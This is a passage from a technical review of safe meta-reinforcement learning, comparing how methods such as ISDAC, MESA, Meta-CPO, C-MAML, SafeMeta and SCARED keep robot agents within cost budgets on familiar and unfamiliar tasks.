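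The theorem concerns reward, but an intermediate step of its proof can also bound budget violations, because it limits the change in the probability of any event in the episode to 2Hε. If the agent's record includes costs, going over the budget is such an event, so the violation rate in the example can rise by at most 2 percentage points. Like the guarantee of Khattar and colleagues, this bound is an average over tasks. If one task in a thousand is unfamiliar and the agent breaks the budget every time it meets that task, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average violation rate.

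### Safety as a probability under the belief

Li and colleagues build the belief into the safety constraint itself. Their safety value Q(s, u), the probability under the belief of staying safe after action u, depends on the information state s = (x, b), which combines the physical state x with the belief b. The best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision now through the value of the decisions that follow:

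Q\*(s, u) = g(s) × Σ O(o | s, u) V\*(s′), with V\*(s) = max Q\*(s, u) over actions u.

Here g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, o is the next observation, and s′ contains the new physical state and the updated belief. The prediction O(o | s, u) is the average of the known tasks' predictions, weighted by the belief b. The agent therefore uses its belief both to predict the next observation and to interpret it.

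This equation has a technical flaw as a basis for learning: a value of zero everywhere also satisfies it. The fixed chance of the episode ending after each step, 1 − γ_h, removes the problem. The equation becomes

Q\*(s, u) = g(s) × [(1 − γ_h) + γ_h Σ O(o | s, u) V\*(s′)],

which has exactly one solution. For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the original one as γ_h approaches 1.

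Suppose that one slip in twenty on the polished floor ends in a fall, that a fall is the only unsafe event, and that the robot can safely stand still after its next step. The robot is nearly sure that its chance of slipping on that step is 0.2, so it computes a safety value of 1 − 0.2/20 = 0.99. The chance is actually 0.5, so the true probability of staying safe is 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975. The calculation is correct given the robot's belief, but because the belief is wrong, a filter that requires at least 0.98 would allow a step it should have blocked.

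Being more averse to risk may not help either. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) presents another method that assesses safety under a belief about hidden parameters, using the worst safety margin along the planned path. This margin is negative if the path becomes unsafe at any point. A designer could go further and plan for the worst task on the list, whatever its probability. For the robot on the polished floor, the worst listed task is the 0.2 floor, where the walkway has an expected cost of 2, so the plan still passes a budget of 3.

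An unfamiliar task can also make the belief update undefined. In the theory of Li and colleagues, the task, state and action fix the reward exactly, so a single reward can be impossible under every known task. The denominator of Bayes' rule is then zero. Simchowitz and colleagues note that any distribution is allowed in this case, and suggest returning to the starting belief as one option. Software that followed the exact formula would at least stop with an error, but the practical algorithm replaces the formula with a neural network, which returns an answer for any input.

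### What the experiments on belief-based safety tested

The practical algorithm, ISDAC, uses an encoder network in place of the belief. The encoder takes the history as input and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over a vector ξ that represents the task. At each step the agent draws one ξ from this distribution. Using that ξ, a task policy proposes an action and a safety critic estimates the action's safety value. If the value is too low, a second policy, trained only for safety, supplies the action instead.

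The replacement action depends on the same ξ as the action it replaces. If the encoder has confidently identified the wrong task, the proposal, the check and the replacement all rely on that error. The critic also receives only the single draw, whereas the theoretical safety value depends on the whole belief.

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In one benchmark, the runner must go forwards or backwards at a speed of at most 6. In the other, it must match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so for targets above 1.5 it has to give up reward to stay safe. The second benchmark has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. They compared ISDAC with PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and with a version of PEARL that penalizes expected cost.

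Over three training runs per method, PEARL earned high returns but took many unsafe steps. The penalty reduced the unsafe steps but left them well above zero. ISDAC kept them near zero with competitive returns. On low targets it did about as well as PEARL, and on high ones it gave up return to stay within the limit. Li and colleagues left out the gradient-based safe methods, including Xu and Zhu's, because they could not get them to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of interaction.

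These results are good evidence that the method works on tasks from the training range. Every test target came from the same range of speeds as the training targets, and the first benchmark has only two tasks. A target speed of 4 would have been out of distribution. Ignoring a small effort penalty, an agent moving at a speed of 1 would receive a reward of −3 for that target, while no target between 0 and 3 would give it less than −2. That one reward would make the exact belief undefined.

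Even so, a wrong belief about the target might not have caused violations. The speed limit and the runner's body are the same for every task within a benchmark, so an agent can be mistaken about how fast it is supposed to run and still learn never to run faster than 1.5. A harder test of belief-based safety would hide the speed limit and vary it from task to task, as Moeini and colleagues do in their locomotion benchmark. An agent that misjudged the task would then also misjudge what is safe.

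### Learned encoders and their uncertainty

We can work out in advance what an exact Bayesian belief will do on an unfamiliar task, but a learned encoder's belief depends on how the network happens to behave on inputs outside its training data.

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) introduced PEARL, whose encoder design ISDAC follows. As *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) sets out, PEARL trains its encoder to minimise

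the average over training tasks of [critic error + D(encoder output ‖ standard bell curve)].

The first term rewards the encoder for encoding information that helps predict returns, and the second pulls its output towards a wide default distribution. Both terms are averaged over training tasks only, so the formula does not penalise a narrow distribution in the wrong place when the experience comes from a task outside the training set.

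PEARL's way of combining evidence adds to the problem. *Improving Context-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Supervised Trajectory Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes how the encoder turns each observed transition into a separate bell curve and multiplies the curves together. Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions (one divided by the variance). If each of 100 transitions yields a curve with a standard deviation of 1, the product has a standard deviation of 0.1, whether or not the transitions agree. If half the curves are centred on −1 and half on +1, the product is a narrow curve around 0, even though none of the original curves was centred there. The network could prevent this by giving strange transitions very wide curves, but it has not been trained to do so. Even then, the overall uncertainty would only stop shrinking, because multiplying by another curve can never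 lower the precision.

VariBAD's encoder is more flexible because it is a recurrent network, which reads the history one step at a time and can in principle become less certain again. A second network, the decoder, helps train it by predicting the episode's past and future rewards from the encoder's output. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) examines the encoder in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. As the agent searched, the decoder ruled out one cell after another, and once the agent found the goal, the variance of the belief dropped close to zero. This confidence was justified, but the goal never moved within a training task, so the encoder had little practice in becoming less certain once it was confident.

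Zintgraf and colleagues expected that, on unfamiliar tasks, VariBAD's inference would be wrong and its policy would be unable to interpret a belief that had not occurred before. They suggested that large decoder errors might reveal an unfamiliar task, although VariBAD does not use its decoder after training.

Some designers treat a sudden change of belief as a danger in itself. *Context-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Adaptable Peg-in-Hole Assembly Tasks* (2024) concerns a robot that inserts a peg into a hole whose position it knows only to within 4 mm. For larger errors, the method retrains the encoder on the spot, steering its output towards values of the task vector that move the peg closer to the hole. One term in the training formula limits how far the belief can move between updates, to avoid unpredictable behaviour. However, this limit also makes a confidently wrong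 belief slower to correct.

### Evidence from agents on unfamiliar tasks

Tests of task-inferring agents outside their training range have mostly measured returns. The widest comparison is in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), which scored each agent on a scale where 0 is the return of an untrained network and 1 is the return of an agent trained from scratch on the test task. In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find a goal on its edge. Training goals lie in one quarter of the edge and test goals in another. The table gives average scores over all such pairs of different quarters and, for the runner, over mismatched speed ranges.

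| Agent | Navigation | Navigation, reward only near the goal | Running at a target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed parameters | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL², gradient updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, fixed parameters | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| VariBAD, gradient updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With fixed parameters, the two agents that infer the task were no better than an untrained network in most of these tests, and in ordinary navigation they were worse. This is what one would expect if they headed for where the training goals had been. The reward in navigation is the negative distance to the goal, so an agent that wanders near the centre does better than one that heads for the opposite edge. Performance recovered considerably when the agents continued learning by gradient updates. But those updates need many episodes on the test task, and Xiong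 and colleagues did not count the harm an agent might do during them.

According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, VariBAD was unstable on out-of-distribution MuJoCo tasks, with total rewards between −100 and −300, while a transformer-based agent stayed around −100. *Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared several training objectives for a PEARL-style encoder, and the one that did best on out-of-distribution tasks was not the best within the training range. So a designer who picks an encoder by its performance on familiar tasks may pick the wrong one for unfamiliar tasks.

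A low return does not show whether the inference or the policy failed. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, come closest to separating the two. Their agent searches a 7 × 7 grid for a hidden goal. The goal is in one of 18 possible cells in training and one of 27 others in testing. The agent has four episodes of 30 steps and can visit every cell within the first two.

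VariBAD reached the best possible return on the training goals but failed on most of the test goals. RL² did fairly well on the test goals early in training, then got worse as it became more specialised. The decoder's predictions suggest why VariBAD failed. Trained in the usual way, the decoder predicted no reward at any test goal, whatever task vector it received. It had learned which cells could hold a goal and did not use the evidence about the current task, in effect giving the test tasks zero probability.

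Lee and Chung then hid the cell from the decoder in 70% of cases during training, so that the decoder had to rely on the task vector. They also trained the policy on imaginary tasks, which combined blended vectors from training tasks with rewards from the decoder. The resulting agent searched the training goals first, moved on to the other cells when it found nothing, and reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. In a two-dimensional plot of the task vectors, the test tasks lay between the inner and outer training tasks, which is roughly where they should be. Lee and Chung conclude that their encoder can represent unseen tasks even when an ordinarily trained policy cannot act on them.

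This differs from the robot with two known floors, which could never represent a third. But a plot of this kind shows only where the vectors lie relative to one another, not how certain the encoder was about them. Most of the test goals also lay between training goals, so success required interpolation. The grid had no obstacles, so searching the training goals first only wasted the agent's time. In a dark room with a collision budget, that search could use up the budget before the agent began looking in the right place.

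None of these studies measures both belief confidence and constraint violation. On familiar tasks, Li and colleagues count unsafe steps without reporting how certain the encoder was, and Zintgraf and colleagues track certainty but their tasks have no costs. Xiong and colleagues, like Lee and Chung, use unfamiliar tasks but report neither costs nor certainty. No other published experiment appears to measure confidence and violations together, so the claim that learned agents break safety limits because they are confidently wrong about the task remains an inference from the theory and the low returns.

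The missing experiment would not be difficult, because ISDAC's encoder already outputs a covariance at every step. A researcher could record it alongside the unsafe steps while gradually moving a hidden speed limit out of the training range. If the violations occurred mostly when the covariance was small, the inference would be at fault, and an alarm based on the agent's uncertainty would not go off when it was needed. If they occurred mostly when it was large, the covariance would be reflecting the encoder's uncertainty, but the policy would be failing to act on it. In that case, a simple rule that switched to a cautious policy whenever the covariance was large could prevent many of the violations.

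## Tests on unseen tasks from the training range

Given enough data, an agent that updates its parameters on a new task can learn things that no training task contained. Between 2021 and 2025, four groups built safe versions of such agents and tested them in simulators. Three of the four call their test tasks "unseen", which can mean either a new task drawn from the training distribution or one outside it, such as a pole longer than any in training. The training and test ranges therefore need checking before the results can count as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

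### What each method updates

The oldest of the four, by Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, meta-trains an estimate of risk and leaves the policy to ordinary learning. The idea is that accident logs from earlier robots can teach a new robot to recognise danger before it has crashed many times itself. The forbidden states are the same in every task and only the dynamics differ. From the logs, a network called a safety critic learns to estimate

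Q_risk(s, a) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where C_t is 1 if the robot violates the constraint t steps after taking action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so at most one C_t is 1, and Q_risk is the probability of a violation with distant ones counting for less. In the pole-balancing and two-legged running experiments γ is 0.8, and the critic rejects any action that scores above 0.1. A certain crash ten steps ahead scores 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and triggers a rejection. At eleven steps the score is 0.09, and the action goes ahead.

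The critic is meta-trained with MAML. In the test environment, it is first fine-tuned for 500 gradient steps (100 in the navigation tasks) on a small log recorded there, and then the agent begins to learn its task by trial and error. When the critic rejects an action, a recovery policy trained to minimise the critic's score picks another. Because the training logs contain many violations, the critic overestimates the risk at first, and its estimates fall as data from the agent's own behaviour come in.

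The other three methods adapt the policy itself. Meta-CPO, by Cho and Sun, samples five tasks at a time in meta-training and makes five updates on each. An update is the change Δ in the policy parameters that solves

maximise g·Δ subject to b + a·Δ ≤ 0 and |Δ| ≤ r,

where g and a are the estimated slopes of return and cost, b is the current cost minus the limit, and r caps the size of the step. If the policy costs 12 against a limit of 10, b is 2, and the update has to lower the estimated cost by at least 2. The outer loop then works out how the starting parameters influenced the result of all five updates. Their software could do this only for small networks, so Cho and Sun used a policy with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and they report unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks.

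C-MAML avoids most of that calculation. Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, treat the adapted policy as if it moved one-for-one with the starting policy, a common shortcut in MAML. The shortcut discards information about how the starting point affects safety, so they add a constraint on the starting policy as well:

maximise the average return after adaptation, subject to
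average cost after adaptation ≤ d and average cost before adaptation ≤ d.

A safety critic that learns from all the training tasks estimates the cost before adaptation. Both constraints are averages over tasks. The updates on each task use either CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian caps the step size in a similar way to CPO but handles cost with a penalty whose weight it adjusts during training.

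Xu and Zhu's method, which later work calls SafeMeta, starts from a policy that is meant to be safe on every task in the training distribution. It then computes each update with a formula:

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp[(A(s, a) − u A_c(s, a)) / η].

A is an action's advantage, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average action in that state. A_c is the same quantity for cost, u is a weight on cost that a separate calculation sets so that the constraint holds, and η controls how far the policy moves. Suppose a robot goes left or right with equal probability, η is 1, and the advantage in both reward and cost is 1 for going right and −1 for going left. The new probability of going right is 88% if u is 0 and 27% if u is 1.5. The formula replaces an inner optimisation over the network's parameters, and Xu and Zhu report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing than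 earlier methods.

### How far the test tasks lay from training

The table lists what each group varied. "Outside" means at least one setting goes beyond its training range, which Kirk and colleagues call extrapolation.

| Experiment | What varied | Training | Test | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA, two navigation tasks | coefficients of the robot's dynamics | 20–25 sampled systems | a new sample | same distribution |
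| MESA, pole balancing | pole length | 0.4–0.8 | 1.0 | outside |
| MESA, runner and ant | which joint has no power | 4 and 3 variants | a new variant | probably outside |
| MESA, weakened runner | power left in certain joints | none or full | 50–95% | between trained values |
| Meta-CPO, Point-Circle | circle radius; wall ratio | 1.0–1.5; 0.65–0.75 | 2.0–2.5; 0.55–0.65 | outside |
| Meta-CPO, Car-Circle-Hazard | circle radius; hazards | 0.7–1.0; 3–7 | 1.2–1.5; 7–12 | outside |
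| Meta-CPO, Point-Button | buttons and hazards (each); spawning range | 3–6; 1.75–2.0 | 6–10; 2.5–3.0 | outside |
| C-MAML, goal navigation | positions of robot, goal and obstacles | 106 layouts | 106 layouts | no held-out layouts described |

Meta-CPO has the strongest case for having tested outside the training range. Its test ranges share at most an endpoint with its training ranges, and Cho and Sun call their test tasks "unprecedented". But judging by the published ranges, the test tasks in two of the three environments were probably not much more dangerous than the training tasks.

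In Point-Circle, a robot earns reward for running round a circle and incurs cost if it crosses a wall on either side. The distance from the centre to each wall, which is the radius times the wall ratio, is between 0.65 and 1.125 in training and between 1.1 and 1.625 in testing. The narrowest test corridor is therefore almost as wide as the widest training corridor, and a robot that always stayed within 0.65 of the centre would have been safe on every training and test task. But the test tasks are harder in that the walls cut off a larger share of the circle, so the robot has to give up more of the rewarding path.

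Point-Button, where a robot must touch one active button and avoid hazards and inactive buttons, is similar. The test tasks have more objects, but Cho and Sun scatter them over a wider area. Dividing the number of hazards by the square of the spawning range gives a rough measure of crowding. It ranges from 0.75 to 1.96 in training and from 0.67 to 1.6 in testing, so no test task is as crowded as the most crowded training task. The measure ignores the exact shape of the area, but accounting for it would not change the comparison. Car-Circle-Hazard is the toughest of the three shifts, because the test tasks have more hazards and Cho and Sun also lower the cost limit from 10 to 5.

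The test pole in MESA's balancing task is also longer than any in the training range, by half the width of that range. A longer pole topples more slowly, so this shift may well make balancing easier.

The labels in MESA's disabled-joint experiments may be the wrong way round. The simulated runner has six joints, and Luo and colleagues recorded training logs for four variants, each with one joint that produces no torque. They describe the test dynamics as unseen, so the joint disabled in the test presumably had full power in every training log, which puts zero power outside that joint's training range. They reserve the term out-of-distribution for a further test, in which certain joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power. The term is correct in the sense that partial failures had zero probability in training. But if the weakened joints were among those disabled in training, their new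 values lie between zero and full power, which were both in the critic's training data. A weakened joint should also hamper the runner less than a disabled one.

C-MAML's test is the closest to training. Daaboul and colleagues used the 106 randomly generated layouts, up to number 300, in which the goal lay within a 140-degree arc. Each layout had ten hazards and ten vases. They report 106 tasks for both meta-training and fine-tuning, and describe no separate test set. Their results therefore measure how quickly a policy specialises to one layout from a mixture it has probably practised on, which is a weaker result than success on a new layout from the same range.

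Xu and Zhu's conference presentation of SafeMeta shows results on test tasks in two of six environments and gives neither the task ranges nor the number of training runs. Without the ranges, readers can't tell whether the test tasks were new draws from the training distribution, where the safety theorem predicts success, or fell outside it, where success would be evidence beyond the theorem.

### Costs during adaptation

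Luo and colleagues count violations during learning in the test environment, over five training runs per method. Their comparisons include an agent that ignores constraints, a version of their own system whose critic learns only from the test log, and a "multi-task" version whose critic learns from all the logs pooled, without meta-learning. The multi-task comparison is the important one because it separates the benefit of meta-learning from the benefit of more data.

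Across the experiments, MESA cut violations in unseen environments by up to a factor of two while earning about as much reward. Its advantage was largest with the disabled joints and small in the navigation tasks, where the MESA paper suggests that changing the dynamics hardly changes which behaviour is safe. In the test with weakened joints, MESA had fewer violations than the multi-task version and ran better. CARL, an older safe meta-learning method, mostly satisfied the constraints with the disabled runner and ant because it made little progress. In the pole task, the only test with a numerical range and a value clearly outside it, MESA performed about as well as the alternatives.

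These counts leave out the violations in the log from the test environment. Luo and colleagues had to record this log before the critic could adapt, and did so by letting a random policy keep running after each violation. The runner's log has 2,400 violating steps out of 40,000, the ant's has 11,200 out of 40,000, and the pole's has 200 out of 1,000. (One fall can account for many such steps.) The comparison between the versions with and without meta-learning is fair because both used the same log, but "half as many violations" doesn't cover the whole process of making a robot safe in a new environment. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the runner's log was enough, which would still contain about 600 violating steps if they were spread evenly. Performance fell when they used an eighth of it.

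Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with ordinary CPO, TRPO, which has no cost constraint, and a meta-trained version of TRPO. They trained each method three times. TRPO earned high returns but went well over the cost limit. CPO was unstable in testing. Meta-CPO brought its cost below the limit, including in Car-Circle-Hazard, where the limit was half that used in training. Since the algorithm receives the limit as an input, the result with more hazards and larger circles is better evidence that gradient updates can adapt a safe policy to tasks somewhat outside its training range.

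However, the costs are averages, and the published curves do not show how many episodes or tasks exceeded the cost limit. Ni and Kamgarpour add that Meta-CPO does not address safe exploration during the test phase. The constraint applies to the adapted policy, but the agent has to gather its adaptation data with earlier policies.

C-MAML's mean cost stayed close to the limit of 5 over 106 layouts and ten rounds of updates, but some individual layouts exceeded it. The extra constraint on the starting policy helped, although some layouts still exceeded the limit with it. A policy pretrained without meta-learning and an unconstrained MAML policy both adapted quickly but at a higher cost, and a random starting policy learned more slowly. Results were similar when averaged over three training runs, and in a version with CPO and a limit of 10.

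Daaboul and colleagues also report the costs for two randomly selected layouts, numbers 122 and 233, before the first update and after each of the ten updates. The table summarises those eleven values for each starting policy.

| Starting policy | Layout 122: mean cost | Readings above 5 | Final return | Layout 233: mean cost | Readings above 5 | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAML | 4.6 | 5 of 11 | 2.70 | 13.6 | 10 of 11 | 2.10 |
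| Pretrained | 5.7 | 5 of 11 | 2.39 | 44.4 | 11 of 11 | 0.06 |
| Random | 5.5 | 5 of 11 | 0.37 | 1.3 | 1 of 11 | 0.53 |

On layout 122 the C-MAML policy is never far above the limit. On layout 233 it starts at almost twice the limit, rises to 31 after the third update, and doesn't fall below 5 until the tenth, by which time it has also become good at the task. The random policy is the safest of the three on this layout because it makes little progress. Two layouts are too few to estimate how often a policy does as badly as C-MAML does on layout 233, but they show that a method can keep its average near the limit while one of the layouts in the average exceeds it for nearly all of adaptation.

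Daaboul and colleagues set the limit at 0.75 in an easier version with nine hazards and one vase. The mean cost of the C-MAML policy was again above the limit in the earlier rounds and came down to it after ten updates.

Xu and Zhu used a stricter measure, the largest cost on any test task, which they plotted at every step of adaptation for up to 15 steps. They compared their method with Meta-CPO, MAML with a cost penalty, and Meta-CRPO, a meta-trained version of another constrained learning algorithm. They report strict compliance with the limits across running and collision-avoidance tasks, along with higher returns. Of the four papers, theirs has the measure that best fits its claim, which is safety at all times during adaptation. When Moeini and colleagues later used SafeMeta as a baseline in experiments that included shifted layouts, their in-context agent outperformed it.

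### From a known range to an unknown one

If an engineer knows the range of conditions a robot will meet, new tasks from that range are the right test. Joint wear, for instance, may vary within limits that a maintenance team has measured. The experiments give reasonable grounds to expect that a meta-trained agent will adapt faster on these tasks than one without meta-training, usually with lower constraint cost. Li and colleagues kept to this design in 2026.

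The results are much less informative about tasks outside the training range, because these methods correct the agent only after it has collected its first episodes with the starting policy, or with a critic that has seen only a small log. Meta-training selected that starting policy for its constraint costs on the training tasks. Even on layout 233, which came from the same set of layouts, the policy's cost was initially twice the limit, and it needed ten updates to recover. A low average cost on tasks within the range does not bound the initial cost or the number of updates needed on a task outside it.

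The tests outside the training range help a little. Meta-CPO coped with larger circles and more hazards, and MESA with a longer pole, but in these tests the agent could keep avoiding the same kinds of thing in roughly the same way. Point-Button scattered some objects into an outer area that had always been clear in training. A starting policy that has learned where the danger usually is could do the most harm there. But the test also changed the number of objects, and Cho and Sun report only the overall cost, so the result does not show how the policy behaved in that area.

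## Tests on layouts outside the training distribution

Moeini and colleagues designed a benchmark that changes where the danger is without increasing it. The robot starts at the centre of a room. Most goals and obstacles are near the centre during training but near the edges during testing.

### The centre-to-edge benchmark

Three of the five environments use this shift. One is the 9 × 9 version of the dark room, with 25 obstacles. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The robot gets 50 episodes of at most 30 steps in each room. The other two are continuous versions in the MuJoCo simulator, for robots called Point and Car. These robots sense their position and orientation but have no range sensors, and they get 20 episodes of at most 75 steps.

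A random generator places obstacles and goals with probabilities that depend on d, the distance from the centre:

training: P(cell) ∝ e^(−αd)

testing: P(cell) ∝ e^(αd)

The experiments use α = 0.5, which makes a cell next to the start about ten times as likely as a corner cell to receive a given obstacle in training, and about a tenth as likely in testing.

To show that the test rooms are out of distribution, Moeini and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the training and test distributions approaches 1, its maximum, as α goes to infinity. In that limit, every training draw falls on the centre cell and every test draw on a corner.

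The experiments are a long way from this limit. With α = 0.5, a single obstacle lands on the outermost ring of cells 18% of the time in training and 62% of the time in testing, and the total variation distance for one obstacle is about 0.49. Goals follow the same formulas, so nearly one training room in five has its goal on the outermost ring. (The proof squares the distance, which would make the split much sharper at the same α, but the description of the generator does not.)

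Training and test rooms overlap much less as whole layouts than they do cell by cell. A typical training room has about five of its 25 obstacles on the outermost ring, while a typical test room has about fifteen. Training rarely produces a room like that, so the test rooms count as out of distribution. But an agent that trains on hundreds of rooms will still have met many goals and obstacles at the edge, though seldom so many at once. This shift is milder than moving the goal to a part of the room that training never used.

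Even a distance of exactly 1 would not prove that the test is hard, because goals placed only on the black squares of a chessboard are also at distance 1 from goals placed only on the white squares.

The shift also makes the start of each episode safer and moves the danger later, near the goal. If the generator picks 25 distinct cells one after another with these weights, each of the four cells next to the start holds an obstacle in about two thirds of training rooms but only about a tenth of test rooms. Low costs in the test may therefore be partly due to first steps that are less risky than those in training.

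### One penalty for all episodes

Moeini and colleagues propose SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), which trains a transformer by trial and error on a stream of rooms from the training distribution. The transformer reads up to 1,500 steps of history, enough to hold an entire test, and its parameters stay fixed after training.

The aim is to maximise total return over K episodes while keeping the expected cost of every episode within the budget δ. The standard approach gives each episode its own multiplier, a weight on the cost of that episode that rises while the episode is over budget. But then the designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, and multipliers for late episodes may get fewer updates than the rest, which makes training unstable. A single multiplier on cost avoids this but also penalises episodes that are already within budget. SCARED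 uses a single multiplier λ and applies it only to overspending. The policy maximises

E[G(τ₁) + … + G(τ_K)] − λ Σ max(0, E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ),

where τ_k is the k-th episode. Then λ changes according to the worst episode:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × max_k (E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ)),

with step size η. Suppose the budget is 10 and three episodes have expected costs of 14, 9 and 6. Only the first incurs a penalty, 4λ, and λ rises by 4η. A rule based on the total would compare 29 with an allowance of 30 and apply no penalty at all.

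The program uses the costs of recorded episodes instead of expected costs. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost, and the cost estimate enters the policy's training loss only for steps from episodes that went over budget. To update λ, the published pseudocode subtracts the budget from the cost of the worst episode in each recorded history and sums the results over a batch of histories. One room can therefore offset another. If the worst episode is 6 over budget in one room and 7 under in another, λ falls.

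The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input. For example, if a robot has a budget of 10 and has hit three obstacles in the current episode, the input is 7. In the dark room, training uses budgets from 1 to 15 and testing uses budgets from 1 to 10, so only the layouts are unfamiliar.

### The fixed-point theorem

Moeini and colleagues prove that if these updates converge, they converge to an optimal solution. A fixed point is a policy and a value of λ that the updates leave unchanged. If any episode had an expected cost above the budget, the update would raise λ, so at a fixed point every episode satisfies the constraint. The penalty is then zero, as it is for any policy that satisfies the constraint. Since the fixed-point policy maximises return minus penalty, no other policy that satisfies the constraint can achieve a higher return. Conversely, every optimal policy belongs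 to some fixed point, provided that a technical condition (a zero duality gap) allows penalties to replace constraints. Moeini and colleagues do not prove that training reaches a fixed point, and leave that to later work.

The theorem does not cover an unseen task. The formal problem defines the expected costs on a new task, but the updates can only use costs from tasks the agent trains on, and both λ and the policy's parameters are fixed before the test begins. A fixed point is therefore optimal for the tasks those costs came from. When those tasks are random training rooms, the expected cost is an average over rooms. A policy could go over budget in every room with fifteen obstacles on the outermost ring and still be feasible on average, because such rooms are rare in training.

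So the case for SCARED on unfamiliar layouts rests on the experiments.

### Return and cost across episodes

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other methods. Safe algorithm distillation (safe AD) trains a transformer to predict the next action in recorded training runs of PPO-Lagrangian, an ordinary safe-learning algorithm that adjusts a cost penalty during training. The hope is that a network that can imitate a whole learning process will also learn when given a new task. The other two methods, MAML with a cost penalty and Xu and Zhu's SafeMeta, update their parameters during the test.

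In the three environments with shifted layouts, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the history grew, and it outperformed all three baselines. Safe AD improved similarly in the dark room, but more slowly and by less. With Point and Car, its return improved but its cost did not fall. Neither gradient-based method learned to behave safely. A variant of safe AD that imitates a single good policy with added noise also failed in the dark room, probably because noise produces random moves rather than a systematic search.

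The test tasks in the other two environments, HalfCheetah and Ant, are unseen but in-distribution. The simulated animal's hidden speed limit is a standard limit times a factor between 0.5 and 1.0, and the test factors were left out of training but come from the same range. (The captions describe all the test tasks as out-of-distribution; the distinction appears only in the text.) SCARED improved in these environments too. In Ant, safe AD's return fell and its cost rose over the episodes. SafeMeta earned higher returns in these tasks but did not reduce its violations.

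These results appear as curves. Kwon and colleagues later re-ran SCARED as the baseline for a shield (described under "Fallback policies and action filters") and printed some of the values:

| Environment | What was new in the test | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | layout | 0.62 | 1.66 | 8 |
| Point | layout | – | 4.0 | 30 |
| Car | layout | – | 2.95 | 30 |
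| HalfCheetah | speed limit | 252.75 | 1.84 | 2.5 |
| Ant | speed limit | 247.8 | 1.34 | 2.5 |

The re-run used budgets of up to 15 in the dark room and speed factors of up to 2.0, so the values may not match the original curves. The costs exclude the first two episodes for Point and the first episode for Car, when the robot has the least information about the room. In Car, the return reached 0.9 around the seventh episode.

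In the dark room, the robot reached the goal in about 62% of episodes, with a mean cost of about a fifth of the mean budget. That is a good result for a robot that cannot see obstacles, but a low mean cost does not rule out violations at small budgets. For example, in HalfCheetah, where budgets ranged from 0 to 5, an agent whose cost was exactly 1.84 in every episode would exceed 37% of the budgets it received.

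The original experiments used a stricter measure. For each budget, Moeini and colleagues took the highest-cost episode in each test and averaged these worst cases over tasks. SCARED's average worst case stayed close to the budget, and they report that nearly all episodes were within it. This is the study's best evidence that SCARED controls its costs on unfamiliar layouts. It is still less informative than a violation rate, because the average can be close to the budget even if some rooms exceed it.

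SCARED's return also rose with the budget in all five environments. Safe AD responded inconsistently, and in the dark room its return tended to fall as the budget grew. The two gradient-based methods performed about the same at every budget. In the re-run, SafeMeta had an average cost of around 6 in HalfCheetah with a budget of 1. In their distillation paper, Kwon and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which SafeMeta had a mean cost of about 2.5 and a return near 210 in the speed-limit tasks. Since SafeMeta hardly responds to the budget, the gap between 6 and 2.5 probably comes from other differences in how the team ran the tests.

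### Histories and parameter updates

Moeini and colleagues conclude from SafeMeta's failure that parameter updates alone, without a history that spans episodes, are not enough to regulate safety during exploration. This is plausible because a policy that receives only the robot's current state has to store the position of every obstacle in its parameters through noisy gradient steps, while a transformer can look up the positions in its history. An ablation also supports the conclusion, since SCARED did worse in the dark room with a history of 150 steps (five full episodes) than with 1,500.

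However, the comparison with the gradient-based methods varies much more than the history. The settings for MAML give cost a fixed weight of 1. In the dark room, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each collision adds 1 to the cost, so reaching the goal after one collision is worth no more than standing still, and after two collisions it is worth less. An agent trained on that objective has little reason to search a room full of invisible obstacles, even with a budget of 10. With a fixed penalty, the objective also doesn't depend on the budget, which would explain why the agent ignores it.

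The sparse reward is also a problem for gradient methods, because an update has no reward to increase until the robot finds the goal. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, which had no costs, MAML did no better than an untrained network when the reward came only near the goal. MAML's trouble in the dark room could therefore come mostly from difficulty finding the goal.

SafeMeta's failure in the speed-limit tasks needs another explanation, because feedback on speed is frequent there. Poor generalisation cannot explain it either, since those tasks are in-distribution. Xu and Zhu reported strict compliance for the same method on their own running tasks, so the result may depend on the settings or the amount of data. Li and colleagues could not get satisfactory results from methods of this kind within their interaction budget, and suggest that such methods may need a lot of experience. Cho and Sun's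 Meta-CPO, which also relies on parameter updates, brought its average cost below the limit on tasks outside its training ranges. Parameter updates can therefore regulate cost in at least some unfamiliar tasks, though perhaps not within 20 or 50 episodes in a room with invisible obstacles.

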